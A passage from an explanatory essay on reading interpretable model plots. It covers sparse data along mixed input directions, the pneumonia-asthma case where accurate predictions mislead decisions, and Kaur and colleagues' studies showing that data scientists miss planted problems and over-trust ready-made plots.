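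Mixed directions make the problem harder to see. Suppose two standardized inputs range from −3 to 3 and have a correlation of 0.9. The difference x₁ − x₂ could be anywhere from −6 to 6, but its standard deviation is only 0.45, so almost all cases lie between −1.3 and 1.3. If a curve is drawn over the whole possible range, nearly 80% of it has almost no data behind it. A reader would see that an average of 40 rooms per household is unusual, but few people know what is normal for a weighted sum of eight inputs.

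Drawing a histogram below each curve to show where the cases lie, or ending the curve where the data become sparse, largely solves this problem for a single axis. Neither method shows whether a particular combination of inputs is realistic. An unusual case can have an ordinary weighted sum when a large positive value in one input cancels a large negative one in another.

### Predictions mistaken for effects

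A curve can also be correct everywhere and still lead readers to bad decisions. Di Cecco cites the best-known example, an additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to data on pneumonia patients in 2015. In the model, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals prioritized patients with asthma for urgent care.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but all of them get intensive care and only 5% die. A model trained on these patients' records would correctly predict a 5% risk of death with asthma and 10% without. If a hospital used these predictions to send asthma patients home, their risk would rise to 20%. The hospital could not foresee this from the model's accuracy or the fidelity of its plot, because both concern risk under the care patients actually received.

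Identifying which input causes the outcome requires information from outside the model, so Zhang and colleagues leave that judgment to experts in the subject.

Readers can also misread the bars of a ridge function, because they look like exchange rates between inputs. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.075 leaves the model's weighted sum unchanged, but in the world, changing x₁ might also change x₂ or have no effect on the outcome. If a bank told a rejected applicant that a smaller loan would make up for a short employment history, it would be right about its model's decision, but not necessarily about the applicant's chance of repaying.

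The pneumonia case also supports using readable curves. A reader who knew medicine could see that the effect of asthma was suspicious, whereas a less readable model could have used the same pattern without anyone noticing. The size of this advantage depends on how often readers notice suspicious effects.

### What readers notice

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with such plots. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several common problems. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as analysts sometimes do with missing values. This produced a conspicuous spike at 38 in the age curve.

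Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One said that age 38 seemed to have the largest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the 6 problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the software because it was popular.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw curves from a generalized additive model, and others saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with nearly the same accuracy. For about half of each group, the researchers rearranged the input names in some plots so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

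The survey gives some support to additive models. People who saw their curves answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots, and found the task less demanding. They were also more skeptical of the model when the names were wrong. (The two groups saw different models as well as different plots, so the plots may not explain all of the difference.)

The wrong names made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but not measurably less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready for deployment, and few could correctly describe what the plots showed. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One participant said the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

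In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners the same census data, with the same spike at age 38, and asked them questions about the data and the model. Those who had ready-made plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, which had none, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Participants who used interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, found them more tiring and still gave less accurate answers.

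The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and a ready-made plot gives them one quickly. However, the control group had the data, the model, hints and some code for extracting the same kind of information, and its members had to make any plots themselves. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn more from curves they have worked to produce, or from examining the data directly, than from ready-made plots. It doesn't show that they understand a model better without curves.

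These two studies belong to a large literature. Kaur and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 papers between 2018 and 2021 that tested explanations of AI outputs on people. Some of those results bear on how large a plot should be. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model's outputs more easily when it had few inputs, but that showing people too much of the model's workings made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

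In both of Kaur's studies, each curve had a single raw input on its horizontal axis, such as age or working hours. These are the easiest curves to read, yet most readers still missed the spike at age 38. Mixing inputs would make the spike harder to find. Only a row whose direction is age alone can show it exactly. A row that mixes age with education spreads the 38-year-olds along the axis, so the spike disappears into the curve. Readers would also have to combine the curve with the bars and add up several rows, which they don't have to do for an additive model.

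Researchers could test this with people by using the check that Selbæk and Hammer automated. They could show one group the two parabolas for x₁x₂, give them values for both inputs and ask for the model's output, or ask whether raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is negative. Another group could answer the same questions from a heatmap. Both plots reproduce the function perfectly, so any difference between the groups would come from how well people can read the plots.
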